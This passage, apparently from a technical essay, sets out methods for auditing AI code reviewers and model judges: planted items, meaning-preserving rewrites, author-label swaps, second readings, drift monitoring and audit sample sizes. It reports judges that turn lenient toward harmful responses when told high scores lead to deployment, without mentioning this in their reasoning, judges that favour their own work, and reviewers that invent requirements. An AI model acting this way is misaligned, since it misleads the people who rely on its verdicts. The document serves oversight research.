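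The reviewer should see the planted test cases under its ordinary prompt. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three models judge the safety of 1,520 fixed responses, and changed only one sentence in the prompt, about what the scores would lead to. One judge, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, flagged 33.1% of one set of subtly harmful responses under the neutral prompt, but 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to the deployment of the model that wrote the responses. A keyword search found no mention of the consequences in any of its written reasoning. A test prompt that differs from the production prompt by one sentence could therefore give the wrong error rate.

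The team has to plant work with a minor flaw as well as sound work, because sound work alone can't reveal a reviewer that enforces a minor rule against one author and ignores it for another.

### Rewriting answers without changing their meaning

If an answer is right, a rewrite that keeps its meaning is also right, so a reviewer that rejects the rewrite has made a mistake. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, calls such mistakes certified because they follow from how the test item was made, without anyone having to judge the case. The same method can show that a verifier has accepted a wrong answer, for example if it accepts 10,001 when the correct answer is 10,000.

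Xin tested four verifiers that compare a mathematical answer with an answer key. Two were settings of the Math-Verify library. The default reads LaTeX, the code mathematicians use for typesetting, and the other reads plain expressions. The third verifier tidies the text and compares it character by character. The fourth looks for an exact match, then compares the numbers, then uses algebra to compare the answers.

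Xin started with 4,990 correct answers and applied 43 transformations in 14 categories, including whitespace and punctuation, fractions and decimals, square roots, sets and unreduced fractions. The result was 307,420 verdicts. The transformations fell into three classes:

- **Certain to preserve meaning.** Adding a full stop after an answer is one example. A rejection counts as a false rejection.
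- **Dependent on conventions.** These include putting a box around the answer or adding a unit. Xin reported the rejections but did not count them as errors.
- **Certain to change meaning.** Adding one to a number is an example. Acceptance counts as a false acceptance.

Xin also scored each verifier only on the categories it claims to handle. On the rewrites that preserved meaning, the results were:

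| Verifier | Returned a verdict | Accepted, of all rewrites | Accepted, of those it judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text comparison | 100% | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| Text, then numbers, then algebra | 87.3% | 87.3% | 100% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 100% | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 100% | 53.8% | 53.8% |

These percentages imply more than 18,000 certified false rejections. Whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of the errors with the LaTeX setting and 74.1% with the plain one. Both settings accepted one half as an answer but rejected it when a full stop followed. Earlier published work estimated that verifiers lose about 6% of correct answers and attributed the loss to the difficulty of reading LaTeX, but tidying the text before checking it could fix much of the problem Xin found.

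The two Math-Verify settings disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites, so recording only the library's name would not identify the reviewer. The verifiers were given different tests based on the categories each is supposed to handle, so the table is not quite a ranking.

The fourth verifier also accepted wrong answers in a regular pattern, because it allows a relative error of one part in ten thousand. When Xin added one to the correct answer, the verifier rejected every result if the correct answer was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 if it was 10,000 or more. You can't infer this threshold from the overall false acceptance rate on the test, which was 16.0%, but it would have been obvious from a list of the accepted answers.

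Xin counted crashes separately from rejections. The fourth verifier crashed on 12.7% of the rewrites, including every set and every unreduced fraction, and was right about all the others. Counting those crashes as rejections would suggest that it compares answers badly, when the problem is that it can't read some of them, which needs a different repair. The confusion is worse with wrong answers, because a verifier that crashed on all of them would then appear to have caught every error.

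A crash can still have the same effect on the author as a rejection. The theorem-proving experiment in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026) retried a crashed verifier three times, then recorded a failed attempt and included the error message in the model's history for later attempts. This happened only a few times, but each time the error message had nothing to do with the model's proof. A verdict field therefore needs a third value, "no verdict", and an auditor should report how crashes affect authors as well as how accurate the verifier's verdicts are.

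Xin's percentages don't measure how often these mistakes happen in training, because models don't produce all 43 kinds of rewrite equally often. Xin also didn't train any models and tested only open verifiers. Without the 2,000 or so synthetic answers, the text comparison's acceptance rate falls from 95.2% to 87.8%, slightly below the fourth verifier's 88.3%.

The same test works on programs. Renaming the variables in a correct function doesn't change its result, so a reviewer checking for correctness should still pass it. The test works less well on prose, where a reader may reasonably prefer one wording. It also doesn't measure whether a reviewer notices real changes. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) compared the two abilities in seven model judges. On a scale from 0 to 1, judges that reliably ignored changes of wording scored 0.945 for that and only 0.319 for responding to changes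 of meaning. A reviewer that passes everything would get a perfect score on harmless rewrites, so a team should also include edits that break the work.

### Swapping the author's name

A team can test whether the stated author affects a reviewer's verdict by submitting identical work twice, in separate sessions, and changing only that label. To separate the effect of the label from that of the true author, Chae and colleagues took a judge's own selections and other models' selections that it had scored about the same. They showed the judge each one both as "your own selection" and as the work of "another language model". Labeling a selection as the judge's own raised its score by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, while the true author made no measurable difference.

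The effect varied between judges and criteria. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for work labelled as its own but did not clearly lower them for work labelled as another model's. GPT-5.5 did the opposite. In a repeat of the test with research proposals, the "own" label raised scores for novelty but slightly lowered them for feasibility. An auditor who looked at only one criterion could therefore miss the bias or get its direction wrong.

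Suppose a team submits each of 200 functions twice, once under a rival model's name and once under the reviewer's own. The reviewer rejects 12 only under the rival's name and 2 only under its own. With pass or reject verdicts, only these 14 functions count in the comparison, because the rest got the same verdict both times. If the label made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.3% of the time.

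A reviewer that recognizes its own style can favor its own work without seeing a label. A swap test could therefore have missed most of the bias that Ansari and colleagues found in medical judges, which appeared even with the names hidden. Comparing the scores from the model that wrote the work with those from outside judges, as they did, would catch it. They calculated that about 119 such comparisons are enough to detect a fairly small difference in scores.

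Disguising the style may not help. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025), the judge paraphrased its competitor's answer so that both answers looked like its own writing, and its preference for its own answer grew. The study's explanation is that, without the difference in style, the judge favoured the answer it agreed with. Agreement is a harder problem than style because a reviewer is supposed to favour answers it believes are right.

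### Second readings and appeals

A second reading checks the reviewer's real work, while the other tests use prepared items. Someone draws a random sample of verdicts and judges the work again without seeing the first decision. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a model judge decided whether reported security flaws matched known ones, and two doctoral students independently checked 50 of the reports. The students agreed with each other every time and with the judge 48 times. In the other two cases, the judge had rejected a correct report.

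Rejections are usually the smaller group, so a team should sample them separately. A random sample of 200 verdicts from a reviewer that rejects 5% of work would include only about ten rejections. The sample should also include anything a filter removed. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) argues that nobody should mark a review run complete until someone has audited what it dropped, because a system can appear more accurate by discarding its doubtful findings. Kwon mentions a code-review tool whose instructions warn against deleting correct comments. The tool keeps no list of the comments it deletes, so its users can't find out how often it deletes correct ones.

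Appeals take less work because the authors choose the cases, but those cases may not represent the rest. If authors appeal 50 of 1,000 rejections and win 20, the overturn rate is 40%, but the auditor still knows very little about the other 950. Some models concede almost any criticism, so they would rarely appeal a wrongful rejection. A low overturn rate may also mean that the person hearing appeals trusts the reviewer too much.

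Overturn rates are more useful when broken down by the coded ground for rejection. If people reverse most rejections for "missing requirement" and few for "wrong output", the reviewer is probably inventing requirements. OpenAI tracks user overrides of its Codex reviewer along with approval and rejection rates, according to Trębacz and colleagues. A team could also put a random sample of unappealed rejections through the same process to check whether the appealed ones were typical.

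### Re-running a fixed set

The easiest way to find drift is to give the reviewer the same work again. *Who Drifted* turns this into continuous monitoring. People label a set of items once, and the current reviewer scores one of them after every few pieces of live work. If the gap between its scores and the human labels changes, the reviewer must have changed, because the items and labels are the same. If live scores fall while the gap stays the same, the work has probably gotten worse.

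The method caught a real change from one Gemini model to another, which had moved the average scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 labelled items and one check for every five pieces of live work, it detected the change in all 60 simulated runs. With 50 items and one check for every twenty pieces, it detected the change in only 4 of 60. On a second dataset, it detected the change in 50 of 60 runs with the larger set. Checking too seldom can also lead the method to misidentify the cause. When the researcher made the judge artificially harsher, the method attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs with the smaller set.

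The usual alternative is to run an ordinary significance test every time a new score arrives. That gave a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed, because each test adds another chance of error. *Who Drifted* treats each check as a bet that the judge has changed. The bets win only if the gap keeps moving in the same direction, and the method raises an alarm when the total winnings pass a threshold. The threshold limits the chance of a false alarm about the judge to 10%, however long the monitoring lasts.

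*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends much smaller sets of 30 to 50 items for yes-or-no labels. That would be enough to detect a large change, such as the one between Claude Opus versions in Guo's study of conference papers, but not a subtle one. The paper also recommends storing a digital fingerprint of the set, so nobody can alter it unnoticed, and deciding beforehand how much change is acceptable.

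A fixed set misses any bias that was there from the start and any mistake on kinds of work it doesn't contain. Bias can also move to a part of the process that nobody is testing. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) gives an example from ride-sharing. After the companies changed what drivers could see about a request, researchers no longer found discrimination in which requests drivers accepted, but they did find it in which rides drivers later cancelled. A code reviewer might stop rejecting one model's changes and start asking for repeated revisions instead.

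### How many cases an audit needs

Suppose a reviewer rejects 5% of one model's work and 8% of another's. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm, an auditor needs roughly this many cases from each model:

cases per group = 7.84 × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.92) ÷ (0.08 − 0.05)² ≈ 1,055

The 7.84 comes from the chosen error risks, and the brackets measure how much the two rates vary by chance. The number rises steeply as the difference shrinks:

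| Rejection rates | Cases per group |
|---|---|
| 5% and 10% | 431 |
| 5% and 8% | 1,055 |
| 5% and 6% | 8,146 |
| 0.07% and 0.14% | About 33,600 |

Using identical work in both groups greatly reduces the number of reviews needed. Suppose a reviewer rejects 4% of items only when they carry one author's name and 1% only when they carry the other's. The difference in rejection rates is again three points, but about 430 items, each reviewed once under each name, are enough to detect it.

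A reviewer can also make no errors in an audit and still wrongly reject some sound work. A reviewer that wrongly rejects a fraction *p* of sound items will accept 100 independent ones with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. That probability is still 5% when *p* is 3%, so a perfect score on 100 planted items can't rule out a rate near 3%. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), a reviewer accepted all 12 clean items, but by the same calculation its false rejection rate could be as high as 22%.

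All of these numbers are valid only if the cases are independent, and often they aren't. Kwon compared two versions of a code-review system on eight programs with planted defects, running each version three times per program. The first version found the defect in 22 of 24 runs and the second in 14. If the 24 runs were independent, a difference that large would arise by chance only 1.7% of the time. But across the eight programs, the first version did better on five and tied on three, and five results in the same direction happen by chance 6.25% of the time. Kwon withdrew the claim that one version was better.

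Rejections can cluster on certain tasks in the same way. If each task contributes *m* cases whose outcomes have correlation ρ, an auditor has to multiply the required number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With five cases per task and a correlation of 0.5, the required number rises from 1,055 to 3,165. Adding tasks helps much more than repeating the same ones. An auditor who compares 20 pairs of models at the 5% level should expect about one false alarm even if the reviewer treats all the models alike, so it is important to choose the main comparisons in advance.

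### When rejections are rare

Some reviewers reject actions so rarely that a company could not collect these numbers in time. OpenAI's illustrative figures for Codex have 7 denials per 10,000 actions. At that rate, it takes about 1.4 million actions to produce 1,000 denials. A team whose agents perform 10,000 actions a day would wait almost five months, and by then the reviewer would probably have been updated, so the denials would come from different versions.

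It takes about 103,000 reviews to collect 1,000 denials, even counting only the actions that leave the sandbox and reach the reviewer. Small teams also accumulate rejections slowly in ordinary code review. In about two and a half weeks under its new rules, Bashi AI merged 18 pull requests on which a reviewer had asked for changes.

In these cases the reasons for each denial matter more than the denial rates. Seven denials are too few to compare two models, but a person could read all seven in an afternoon, check each witness and find out whether the agent could have gone ahead safely. If two of the seven cite a rule that doesn't exist, the company has found a fault without any statistics. If the reviewer gave no reasons, the company would have to reconstruct each case or wait for more denials.

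A team can get some of the missing numbers by planting harmless requests, and it can submit as many as it likes. The planted requests would have to resemble the borderline ones that the reviewer denies, because a thousand approvals of obviously harmless commands would reveal little about how it handles borderline requests.

### When to audit, and who should do it

A team needs to rerun its fixed set on a schedule, as well as after any known change of model or prompt. *Auditing a Moving Target* explains that a company can't rely on noticing every change, because a provider may replace the model behind a name, or change how it delivers the same model, without announcing it. A sudden rise in rejections or overturned appeals should also lead to an audit. So should a new author model, because a reviewer that was fair to the old one hasn't been tested on the new one's style or mistakes.

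In a framework that Kwon quotes, the US standards agency NIST calls for regular assessment by independent assessors or by internal experts who did not help build the system. The team that owns the author model is also a poor choice of auditor, since it would benefit from overturned rejections. Manji led the team, ran its agents and chose which incidents to report, and acknowledges that having an engineer re-run the analysis would have been a stronger check. The auditor should keep the planted items and their labels where neither the authors nor the reviewers can read them.

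Reading thousands of rejections is expensive, so companies will want a model to do much of it, but that model may share the reviewer's faults. Choosing a model from another company doesn't solve the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one set of comparisons. The judges made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have, and the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also found that mixing model families did not make errors independent when the judges shared a prompt.

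A difference in ability seems to help more than a difference in maker. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, errors correlated at about 0.4 between two frontier models but only 0.07 between a frontier model and a small open one. But the small models were right only about two thirds of the time, so their disagreement justifies having a person check a verdict, not overturning it. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure which mistakes the judges share before relying on their agreement.

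Several tests don't need an auditing model's opinion. Xin's rewrites come with the right verdict, an auditor can run a failing input, and people label the fixed set. For second readings, people should read the cases on which the two models disagree and a random share of those on which they agree. Suppose 100 of a reviewer's 1,000 rejections are wrong and the auditing model disputes only 40 of those 100. People who read just those 40 would conclude that the reviewer's error rate was 4%, when it was 10%. A random sample of 200 from the other 960 rejections would contain about a dozen of the remaining mistakes, enough to show that the auditing model was missing them too.
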